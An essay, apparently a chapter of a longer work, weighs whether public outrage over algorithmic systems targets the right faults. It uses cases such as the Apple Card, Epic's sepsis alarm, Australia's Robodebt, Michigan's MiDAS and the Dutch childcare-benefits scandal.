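Experiments give another reason to doubt this view. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies in which people read about gender discrimination in hiring, by either an algorithm or a person. Those who read about an algorithm were less outraged, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible.

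If the same is true outside experiments, an unfair decision would usually cause more anger if a person made it than if an algorithm did. That counts against the idea that people single out algorithms for blame. But it supports the critics' suspicion that algorithms are useful to the people in charge, since participants in these studies judged the company less harshly when it had used one.

The experiments may not fit England very well. Their explanation depends on prejudice, but the students' complaint did not, because marking someone down for their school's past results is unfair whether or not anyone is prejudiced against them. The participants were reading about strangers, while the students were losing their own university places. Nobody knows whether people would have been angrier if a committee had lowered the same grades by hand.

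I think the excuse mostly failed in 2020. Twitter users blamed the government as well as the algorithm, newspapers mocked the Prime Minister's remark, and he made it nine days after the government had already backed down. Parents, teachers and much of the press also sided with the students. This kind of excuse should work better when the victims are few or poor and most people who hear about the case, like the participants in the experiments, don't know them. The Dutch claimants whom councils sorted with the fraud scorecard were in that position.

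## The view that outrage picked the wrong faults and the wrong cases

Some researchers who criticize the public outrage distrust automated systems as much as the protesters do. They say the public asks whether a tool is biased before asking whether it works, and that journalists and lawmakers respond to vivid cases while neglecting common ones.

### Does it work?

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many AI systems in use do not work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this. It calls taking a system's performance for granted the "functionality assumption". Critics of technology make this assumption just as its sellers do, because a powerful product is more alarming. For example, people feared that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica could steer voters with personality profiles, but its product was barely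 better than chance at scoring personalities correctly.

A product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, so there is no need to argue about whether it is fair. Raji and colleagues complain that audits of hiring software mostly check the "four-fifths rule", under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's, and rarely check whether the software picks good employees. A lottery that picked men and women at the same rate would pass such an audit. The Dutch fight over SyRI fits this view, since it was mainly about secrecy, privacy and discrimination, and the court did not require proof that the system worked.

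Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, who study technology and law, made a more radical argument in a 2018 essay. They said that trying to fix bias diverts attention from whether to build a system at all. A city could spend years making police facial recognition equally accurate for every skin colour without debating whether the police should be able to identify everyone who walks past. Raji and colleagues' objection no longer applies once a tool works, but this one grows stronger, because an accurate tracking tool can do more harm than an inaccurate one.

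### Four classes of failure

Raji and colleagues started from a public repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies. They kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them by what went wrong.

Some tools attempt impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that could supposedly tell from a person's face whether they were a criminal, "with no racial bias". Testing for bias could not have fixed it, because there is no plausible link between a face and a tendency to commit crime. Other tasks are impossible in practice. Software that predicts where crimes will happen needs accurate records of past crimes, but police records depend on which victims come forward and where officers patrol.

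Engineering failures come from choices made while designing or building a tool. In 2011 Idaho built a formula to limit how much help people with developmental and intellectual disabilities could get from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. When recipients reported sudden, drastic cuts, the state said the formula was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it, revealing that the designers had thrown out two thirds of their records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. The officials who heard appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula's results.

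The same class includes the voice recognition that the testing company ETS used in 2015 to look for cheating in English tests taken by foreign students in Britain. ETS declared 58% of 58,459 tests invalid and another 39% questionable. The Home Office, which runs immigration, began cancelling visas although it could not check the results itself. About 12,500 people appealed and 3,600 won. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%, which weakens Raji and colleagues' claim that it is often easier to measure whether a tool works than to settle other complaints.

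Post-deployment failures appear only when real people use the tool. When asked what to do if someone has a seizure, Google's search engine returned a list of things not to do, because its language model could not handle the negation. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which made false matches more likely.

Communication failures happen when sellers misdescribe what a product can do. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran Amazon's facial recognition software on members of Congress at its default setting, and it wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should accept only matches with 95% or 99% confidence. But its sales material had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that users did not read.

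The researchers chose cases in which technology had failed, so their examples show how tools fail but not how often. They also wrote before ChatGPT, and today's AI does far more of what its sellers promise. A newer tool may be excellent at some tasks but not others, so the useful question is usually whether it is valid for a particular task and group of people.

### Old laws for broken products

Raji and colleagues think the focus on bias led people to overlook ordinary remedies. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading product claims without proving that the seller meant to deceive. It can also act against practices that cause consumers substantial injury they could not reasonably avoid. Buyers have an implied warranty that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Under product liability law, an injured person can sue the maker of a defective product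 even if somebody else bought it. As of 2022, however, no such case over defective software had ended in a verdict against the maker.

Discrimination cases also become easier. If a tool rejects many more women than men, a court first considers whether it predicts what it is meant to predict, so the defendant can lose because the tool does not work, before the court has to decide how much inequality is too much. Raji and colleagues also suggest industry standards, performance requirements in purchasing contracts, and internal audits modelled on those in aerospace. They admit that it is far from enough for companies to check themselves.

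These remedies mostly suit customers. When a benefit claimant is accused because of a faulty fraud score, the warranty belongs to the agency that bought the software. The claimant's best legal argument is against the agency, because officials may not make arbitrary decisions.

### Apple Card: the complaint about sex

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019, and Goldman set the credit limits. On 7 November a tech entrepreneur named Hansson complained on Twitter that Goldman had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. He blamed sex discrimination by an algorithm that customer service staff could not explain. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that the same thing had happened to him and his wife, and that it was "Hard to get to a human for a correction", according to PaymentsJournal.

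Goldman raised both women's limits within days and dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing. The New York State Department of Financial Services then examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found that men and women with equivalent credit records had similar results. It found no evidence that Goldman had intentionally treated women differently, or that a neutral rule had unlawfully disadvantaged them. Goldman could explain its decision on every person who had complained to the department. Many couples believed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal limits, but their individual records differed. For instance, often only one partner was named on the mortgage.

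Unlawful sex bias in Goldman's decisions accounts for roughly none of the low limits, as far as the regulator could measure, so it fails the test for a main cause. But comparing people with similar credit records cannot detect unfairness in the records themselves. If a couple puts only the husband's name on the mortgage, the wife has a thinner record and may get a lower limit. The regulator acknowledged that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate old inequalities. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, argues that sociologists have more specific terms than "bias" for the way society keeps reproducing inequality.

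### Apple Card: the unanswered disputes

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, penalised both companies over a different problem, their handling of disputed charges. When a customer disputes a charge in writing, the lender has 30 days to acknowledge the dispute and at most 90 days to resolve it. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Goldman found that between August 2019 and at least December 2021 the bank sent late, or never sent, about 157,000 acknowledgements and about 145,000 letters resolving disputes. Customers could not tell whether they had to pay a disputed charge to avoid interest. In hundreds of cases Goldman reported customers to credit agencies before resolving their disputes.

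In June 2020 Apple added a second form to the dispute process in its app. When tens of thousands of customers did not fill it in, Apple never passed their disputes to Goldman, and nobody investigated them, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2024) against Apple. The bureau also found that Apple and Goldman had led customers to expect interest-free instalments automatically when they bought an Apple device with the card. Thousands complained that they had paid interest instead.

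Goldman's board heard four days before the launch that the disputes system was "not fully ready". The contract let Apple seek $25 million for every 90 days of delay Goldman caused. The CFPB ordered Goldman to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty, and fined Apple $25 million. Neither company admitted or denied the findings. The bureau ended its order against Apple in September 2025, after Apple paid the fine, according to the CFPB's *Apple Inc*.

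The critics are largely right about this case. The public argued about sex discrimination, while a rushed launch left well over 100,000 disputes without a proper answer. The penalties came from ordinary consumer law, as Raji and colleagues would have recommended, and required no new rules about algorithms.

However, Wozniak's remark about reaching a human was close to the real problem, and the New York regulator agreed that better customer service would have prevented much of the confusion. The disputes system had already been failing for more than two months when the first tweets appeared. If regulators and reporters had pursued the complaints about service as eagerly as the one about sex discrimination, they might have found those failures sooner. The failures continued for at least nine months after New York published its report.

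### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It accounts for an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis so that staff can act early, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

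Researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test of Epic's sepsis model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. In 63% of comparisons, the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At the cut-off the researchers tested, it raised an alarm in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays, but only about one alarm in eight was for a patient with sepsis. It missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis and caught only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly.

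*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 47% to 83% for other hospitals on the same measure, so at worst the model did slightly worse than chance. One likely reason for the variation is that the model counted antibiotics as a warning sign. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so some alarms may have given doctors no new information.

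Even Raji and colleagues may have mistaken this failure for bias. They write that the 2021 test found the model "discriminated against under-represented demographics". In statistics, though, "discrimination" means the ability to tell two kinds of patient apart, which is what later researchers mean when they call the model's discrimination poor.

Richards and colleagues note that when the test results came out, an Epic spokesperson said hospitals could adjust the model to their own practice. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can train further on data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). They set the cut-off at each system so that both versions would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

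| Measure, range across four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a sepsis patient above another patient | 65% to 84% | 82% to 92% |
| Alarms that are for a patient with sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version is clearly better, but at least 74 of every 100 alarms are still false. The cut-off score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a neighbour's setting could get very different results. The reported results also exclude the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases that began within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

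It is hard to say how much harm the first version did, because doctors recognise many sepsis cases without an alarm. The harm would be treatment delays that a better alarm would have prevented, plus staff time spent on false alarms. A patient whose sepsis the software misses sees only that treatment came late, and has no reason to suspect the software's score. The Stanford residents, by contrast, could see at once that the vaccine list was wrong.

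Epic's model improved without public anger, because doctors tested it and published the results. That weakens the idea that institutions correct themselves only under public pressure. But the correction was slow and incomplete. Goldman raised the two women's limits within days, while four years passed between the first and second versions of Epic's model. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version, according to Epic.

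### Who gets an answer

The AI Incident Database gives some support to the critics' other claim, that attention goes to vivid cases. Richards and colleagues studied the 48 of its 962 incidents that had at least one report marked as a response. Editors had meant to mark statements by the organisations that built or used the AI, but they also marked reactions from victims, parents and politicians. Only five of the 163 marked reports were official statements that those organisations had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had started to post racist messages.

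Incidents were more likely to get a response when nobody knew who had built or used the AI. Such incidents made up 9% of the total but 29% of those with a response. Four in five of these anonymous incidents involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI. Incidents in which the same organisation had built and used the AI made up 45% of the total but only 33% of those with a response.

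The best-documented case began at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023, when students circulated AI-generated nude pictures of female classmates. One 14-year-old girl said there were more than 30 victims. The police never recovered the images, so they struggled to trace whoever made them. Parents organised meetings, and the girl and her mother lobbied lawmakers in Washington. New Jersey promised a new law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill to criminalise sharing such images without consent.

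Richards and colleagues think people demanded laws because the victims had no way to get redress. Someone harmed by a company's product can complain to the company or sue it, but these girls had nobody to sue, and only legislators could help them. This is plausible, though sexual images of schoolchildren would probably have caused an outcry even if the police had found the culprit.

In calling for new laws, legislators also concentrated on punishing the people who make or share the images, and paid little attention to the social media companies whose services let them stay anonymous. A criminal law will deter few makers if most of them remain untraceable.

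Some serious harms drew little response even though it was clear who was responsible. Government bodies were the users in 37% of the incidents where one known organisation built the AI and another used it, and a third of those involved the police. Richards and colleagues found only one response from this group, in Detroit, where the police changed how they used facial recognition after three wrongful arrests and a successful lawsuit.

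These figures come from a small and uneven sample. Almost all the news reports in the database are in English, and a few people submitted hundreds of them. Twenty-eight of the 163 responses came from one incident. The number of reports on an incident depends partly on how long a volunteer kept looking, so it is a poor measure of public attention.

### What the news puts first

A larger study measured coverage directly. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find those that described a harm or risk from AI and to sort what each one described. Of the resulting 16,312 articles:

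- 50.6% covered harms to society, mostly to jobs and the economy or through deception, for example in elections;
- 32.9% covered legal matters and rights, including privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%);
- 14.2% covered effects on people's minds, such as over-reliance on AI;
- 8.3% covered dangerous or abusive content, including sexual deepfakes;
- 7.2% covered threats to humanity's existence;
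- 1.9% covered the environment.

Articles could fall into several categories, and about one in eight involved discrimination, so bias did not dominate the news. This counts against the broadest version of the critics' claim, at least after 2022, when much of the coverage was about chatbots and faked content.

The study cannot show whether reporters neglected tools that do not work. The researchers created a category for poor performance, but the language model could not reliably sort six of the twelve broad categories, so they dropped the one that included it. The sample also excludes Latin America and articles behind paywalls. The researchers retrieved only 26% of the articles they had selected, and the model put about 15% of 1,060 checked summaries into a plainly wrong category.

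### When bias is the failure

Defenders of the protesters reply that bias is often a kind of malfunction, since facial recognition that fails on darker-skinned women does not work for them. Raji and colleagues themselves mention a hospital algorithm that put healthier patients ahead of sicker ones, mostly harming Black and poorer patients. Complaints about bias can also uncover faults that affect everyone. The ACLU's test drew attention partly because people of colour were over-represented among the 28 false matches, but it also exposed an unsafe default setting.

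Bias is also easier to see than general failure. A tool's maker can quote 90% accuracy overall even if the tool is wrong half the time for a small minority, but anyone who compares groups will find the problem. This is the best argument for bias audits, and laws that require them could catch faults that an overall average hides.

The reply depends on how people respond to the difference in error rates. Suppose a tool is wrong about 30% of women and 10% of men. Its makers could improve it for women until both rates are 10%, or make it worse for men until both are 30%. Either change removes the difference, but only the first reduces the harm. The campaign therefore has to demand a lower error rate as well as an equal one. Part of the dispute over criminal risk scores is about which kind of equality to demand.

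### Vivid cases as examples

Vivid cases can also stand for common ones. The Westfield pictures were unusually well reported, but the database contains dozens of other deepfakes by unknown makers, and a law passed because of one school would apply to all of them. People have often blamed the driver for crashes involving driver-assistance software, but when Teslas began hitting parked police cars and fire engines, some reporters asked why the company could sell a system it admitted was unfinished. Those crashes were unusual, but the question applied to every driver who used the software.

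This works only if the vivid case shares its main cause with the common ones. The Apple Card case did so only in part. Almost all the people who complained to New York's regulator were used to getting credit and were surprised by a refusal or a low limit. The people whom credit scoring hurts most tend to have short credit records or none, or to have borrowed from payday lenders, who typically report unpaid loans to credit agencies but not repaid ones. The regulator used the affair to explain this and to call for stronger laws on credit scoring. Apple and Goldman sped up appeals, made the website clearer and set up a programme to help rejected applicants qualify, through which nearly 5,000 people had got a card by March 2021.

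## Australia's Robodebt: automation or an unlawful calculation

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government billed hundreds of thousands of people for welfare overpayments that many of them had never received. The debts were calculated by a simple division that would have been unlawful even if a clerk had done it, but the scheme became known as Robodebt, a name that implies a machine was at fault. Robodebt is therefore a good test of the view that outrage blames algorithms for human decisions, especially as a royal commission later questioned the people responsible.

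### How the scheme calculated a debt

Australians who work while on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. The Social Security Act 1991 ties the payment to what a person actually earned in each fortnight, so that people get help when they earn little. Employers report a total for the financial year to the tax office and do not have to say when in that year the person worked.

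Human Services, the department that paid benefits, had compared the two sets of records for years. The Royal Commission explained in its overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that a mismatch used to be only the start of an investigation. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest and most likely overpayments. Before raising any debt, they read the file, asked the recipient about the difference and, if that did not settle it, made the employer supply more detailed pay records.

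Under Robodebt, the department relied on the tax office's figure unless the recipient could disprove it. From 2016 it sent people a letter telling them to explain the mismatch online. If they did not reply, could not provide acceptable evidence or confirmed the yearly total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. If the average was more than a person could earn without losing some of their benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. It could also add a 10% penalty, as though the person had failed to report a change in income.

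Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reports paying her A$26,000 that year. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 every time she reported.

If the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, she would be entitled to 550 − 0.5 × 850 = A$125 on earnings of A$1,000. She therefore seems to have been overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights. The calculated debt is A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with the penalty, although she owes nothing.

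If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the system would have put A$2,000 in each fortnight she worked and nothing in the others, and no debt would have appeared. Averaging also does no harm to someone who earns the same amount every fortnight of the year. Peter Whiteford, a social security expert at the Australian National University, advised the commission that the scheme was based on an assumption of stable earnings, although experts had long known that many recipients did not have them, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that about 53% of Australia's casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied between pay periods. The same article quotes a claimant who, much like the woman in the example, had worked full-time for six months and then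 claimed a student benefit.

### The complaints of 2016 and 2017

In September 2016 Human Services went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, the number of cases its officers used to review in a year. By Christmas the newspapers and social media were full of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom first heard about the debt from a debt collector. Campaigners used the hashtag #NotMyDebt.

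People complained that a robot was accusing them and that nobody at the department had checked its work. They also objected to having to prove their innocence. The department was asking about jobs from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Staff had left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

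GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures* reports a complaint from within the technology industry that the "Robo" label had unfairly made people think of all AI in government as evil. Robodebt involved no learned model. The Royal Commission described the automation as a set of fixed business rules and called it "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

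Campaigners found the error despite the label. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, to say that averaging produced wrong debts because it ignored what people had earned each fortnight. It also objected to the penalty, the faulty website, the difficulty of getting old pay records and the use of debt collectors without warning.

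Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* records other faults that a Centrelink worker reported to a journalist in January 2017. According to the worker, the system counted some income twice, included income that should have been exempt, and charged penalties where none applied. Staff were not allowed to check its results against evidence that the person or employer had already supplied. Tudge dictated comments for the journalist less than 15 minutes after hearing of the allegations, but they did not address the incorrect debts.

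Campaigners objected to income averaging within about three months of the full launch, but the government kept using it for almost three more years. Government lawyers had raised the same objection two years before the campaigners did, though the campaigners could not have known this.

### What officials and ministers did with the legal advice

In late 2014 Human Services showed its idea of averaging income to Social Services, the department responsible for welfare policy. Lawyers at Social Services replied that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, and that averaging might not comply. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

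In February 2015 Human Services sent ministers a briefing that mentioned the need for a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the proposal and work on the legal changes.

By 3 March the draft for Cabinet stated that no new law was necessary. It left out averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change. The commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan no longer needed legislation. A bill would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively and would have met strong opposition in parliament. Cabinet approved the measure as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

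Officials had another warning from the 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of the people contacted got in touch with the department. They could therefore expect about 60% of cases to end in a debt based on averaging. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had such a debt, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Throughout 2016, managers told the minister about record numbers of reviews and savings but not about the problems that staff had raised.

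### Why tribunals and watchdogs did not stop it

People with a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its members cancelled a number of debts because an average alone could not prove what someone had earned, and on 8 March 2017 one member explicitly found the method unlawful, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. Human Services corrected the debts of the people who had won but kept using averages for everyone else. It did not appeal the decisions, although an appeal might have led to a more authoritative ruling. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants could not use them.

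The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new internal legal opinion, which cited no law or court decision, that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The department handed over the 2014 advice only when pressed, falsely explaining that Human Services had changed the process since then. The Ombudsman's report of April 2017 criticised technical problems but stated that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers cited the report for years to answer critics. In 2019 Human Services persuaded the Ombudsman to leave legality out of a follow-up report.

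In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told the Department of Social Services in a draft opinion that the method was not permissible. The department never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

Two claimants took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who confirmed in September that averaged income could not prove a debt without further evidence that the person's income was steady. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone, and it settled the second case, Amato, with a court declaration that such averaging could not establish a debt.

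Public anger did not stop Robodebt the way it stopped England's exam grades. Carney (2026) notes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that only the courts brought the scheme down, and only on a point of law. Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, had criticised averaging in an article that a tribunal member relied on in 2018. The commission thought that dropping or drastically revising the scheme in early 2017 would have prevented an enormous amount of hardship. Ministers instead attacked the complainants in the media. The commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them, and found that none of these deaths had led to a review of the whole scheme.

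### Averaging or the computer

Without averaging, the department would have needed evidence of what each person earned in each fortnight before demanding money. It had no such evidence for the three quarters of early online cases that ended in an averaged debt, so it could have sent few of those demands. Averaging therefore meets the test for a main cause. Some harm would have remained, since the system double-counted some income and people would still have had to search for old payslips.

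It is harder to say what would have happened without the computer. The department tried something close to this in 2015, when staff handled cases by hand but still used the tax figures to raise a debt if nobody replied. Those debts were just as wrong and unlawful. The court declared in Amato that an average could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed, which applies to human decision-makers too. Before Robodebt, officers seldom averaged income, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence to support the result.

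The computer mainly increased the number of debts. Carney gives the total as 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Automation was probably responsible for well below 90% of the harm, and nobody can say whether its share was above half. The share would be about 90% if officers had kept to the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, which would have produced at most 80,000 debts in four years. But those reviews were slow because officers had to collect evidence, and an officer who only has to divide a yearly total by 26 can get through far more files. The online system also worked so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff, and the scheme carried on.

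Carney doubts that Robodebt should even be called automated decision-making, since it mostly removed the human investigation from an existing process. Protesters were complaining about that removal. An official with only the same average to work from would have approved the same debt. The important check was the call to the employer, which the department dropped to save money.

Claimants who objected to bearing the burden of proof were also, in effect, objecting to averaging. If the department had been required to prove each debt, it could not have relied on an average, because an average does not show what a person earned in a particular fortnight. The protesters were largely right about Robodebt, even though its nickname was misleading.

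### Michigan's MiDAS

An American scheme from the same years contrasts with Robodebt. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide fraud cases as well as flag them. Michigan's fraud penalties were the highest in the country, at four times the amount in dispute. The state also took money from people's wages and seized their tax refunds.

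The system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud by August 2015, when the agency stopped automatic decisions. The agency and the federal Department of Labor later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, called the error rate outrageous and demanded a review of all the cases, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.

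A larger review covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The State of Michigan separated the cases that the computer had decided alone from those it had passed to an investigator:

| Who decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency overturned 43,928 fraud findings in all. It owed US$20.8 million in refunds, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*.

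These figures allow a rough version of the test. About 34,000 of the computer's own findings were wrong and about 6,000 held up. If investigators had handled those cases too, caught the same 6,000, and been wrong in 44% of their findings, they would have made about 4,700 false findings instead of 34,000. Total false findings across both groups would then have fallen by about two thirds, which would make letting the computer decide a main cause. If the investigators had instead found fraud in all 40,195 cases and been wrong in 44% of them, the total would have fallen by only 38%.

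The higher estimate is more realistic, because the review counted only cases that ended in a penalty. Cases that investigators dropped as baseless would not appear in the figures. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, since cases were not randomly assigned to investigators.

Investigators also got 44% of their findings wrong, so something else was failing. The state refused to explain why MiDAS produced so many false accusations. Government Technology reported that appeal rulings and internal records suggested a problem with data imported from a 30-year-old computer system. Officials would neither confirm nor deny this. Proving fraud also generally requires showing that somebody lied on purpose, which a mismatch between two records cannot do.

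In Michigan, the demand for a person to decide was therefore close to right. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency kept MiDAS but now requires staff to investigate and decide cases, a change it confirmed in a 2017 court agreement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

### Repayment and punishment in Australia

In May 2020 the Australian government promised to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on income averaging. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, and in total it repaid or wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. In November 2020 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million in compensation.

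The claimants later reopened that settlement, after the royal commission revealed how much officials knew. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people. The government planned to pay them before the end of 2026 and to exempt the money from tax and income tests, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. Parliament passed the necessary bill in September. Carney puts the total cost of refunds, write-offs and settlements at A$2.4 billion, more than the whole package was supposed to save.

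In a sealed chapter of its report, the royal commission referred six people, five officials and Morrison, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Nobody has faced criminal charges over those referrals. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two of the officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services in 2015 while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because their key admissions to its investigators were not admissible in a criminal trial. The government had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning, and she called the outcome "grossly disappointing",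 according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’: robodebt victim’s despair* (2026).

### The law that is still missing

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which addressed the concealment of legal advice. It recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations of its own, and reported that the government had since implemented those on the budget process and the Ombudsman.

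Two other recommendations were about automation. One was that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, under which people could seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and outside experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The other was that it consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. One lawyer summed up the whole report as "There should have been a human in the loop", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. That summary leaves out how much of the report was about lawyers, ministers and Cabinet papers.

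The framework does not exist yet. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and the government announced in July 2026 that the Attorney-General would develop it. In September, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which would require risk assessments, notice to the people affected, a power for humans to override high-risk systems and a public register under the Ombudsman. Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026) reports that the government was unlikely to support the bill because it was working on its own plan, and that at least 23 federal agencies used automated decisions but only four disclosed this on their websites.

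Carney thinks that even the reforms already in force would do little against a legal scheme that was as harmful as Robodebt. A wronged claimant now has a better chance of correcting an individual debt, but correcting debts one at a time is too slow when a department can send 20,000 notices a week. Carney also objects that the government's consultation asked how to balance openness against protecting sensitive information, when welfare algorithms should be public. The formula used to decide how much help an unemployed person gets finding work is still secret, and the government publishes no error rates for it.

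Another automated welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, has since had a similar problem. It suspends or cancels payments to unemployed people who miss their obligations. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that the employment department had failed to update the system to reflect a change in the law. The department had begun suspending the harshest penalties in 2024, and in October 2026 it confirmed that they would resume, with IT changes and better staff training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*).

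## Dutch childcare benefits: a risk model or a harsh law

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because its benefits office, then part of the tax authority, had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents claiming childcare benefits as fraudsters. The office demanded repayments that often ran to tens of thousands of euros. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Unlike Robodebt, the affair involved a learned model, which gave each claim a risk score based partly on whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen.

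At first, parents complained that the office had stopped their benefit without saying why, ignored their evidence and called them fraudsters. They did not mention the model, because the office had told the public almost nothing about it. Their case became a national scandal in 2018, and the dispute over nationality and algorithms grew in the following years.

### From a claim to a debt

The benefit began in 2005 and helps parents who work or study pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households receive it, according to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The state covers up to 96% of the costs for parents on low incomes and a third for those on high incomes. Parents pay the rest, known as their own share. The office pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so even an honest family may have to pay something back.

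From April 2013 to November 2019 the office ran the model every month before making payments. Its analysts had trained the model on past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect, and a new claim scored higher the more it resembled the incorrect ones. The model combined dozens of indicators, including income, hours of childcare, distance from home to the childcare centre and Dutch citizenship. The weights changed over time. Staff then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for.

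According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), staff could see the claim but not why the model had given it a high score. They wrote to the parent asking for evidence, such as the childcare contract and proof of payment. Amnesty says the office suspended the benefit of everyone the model selected. The office says in *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) that it held back payment on new claims, but that parents who had reported a change kept their old amount until staff decided.

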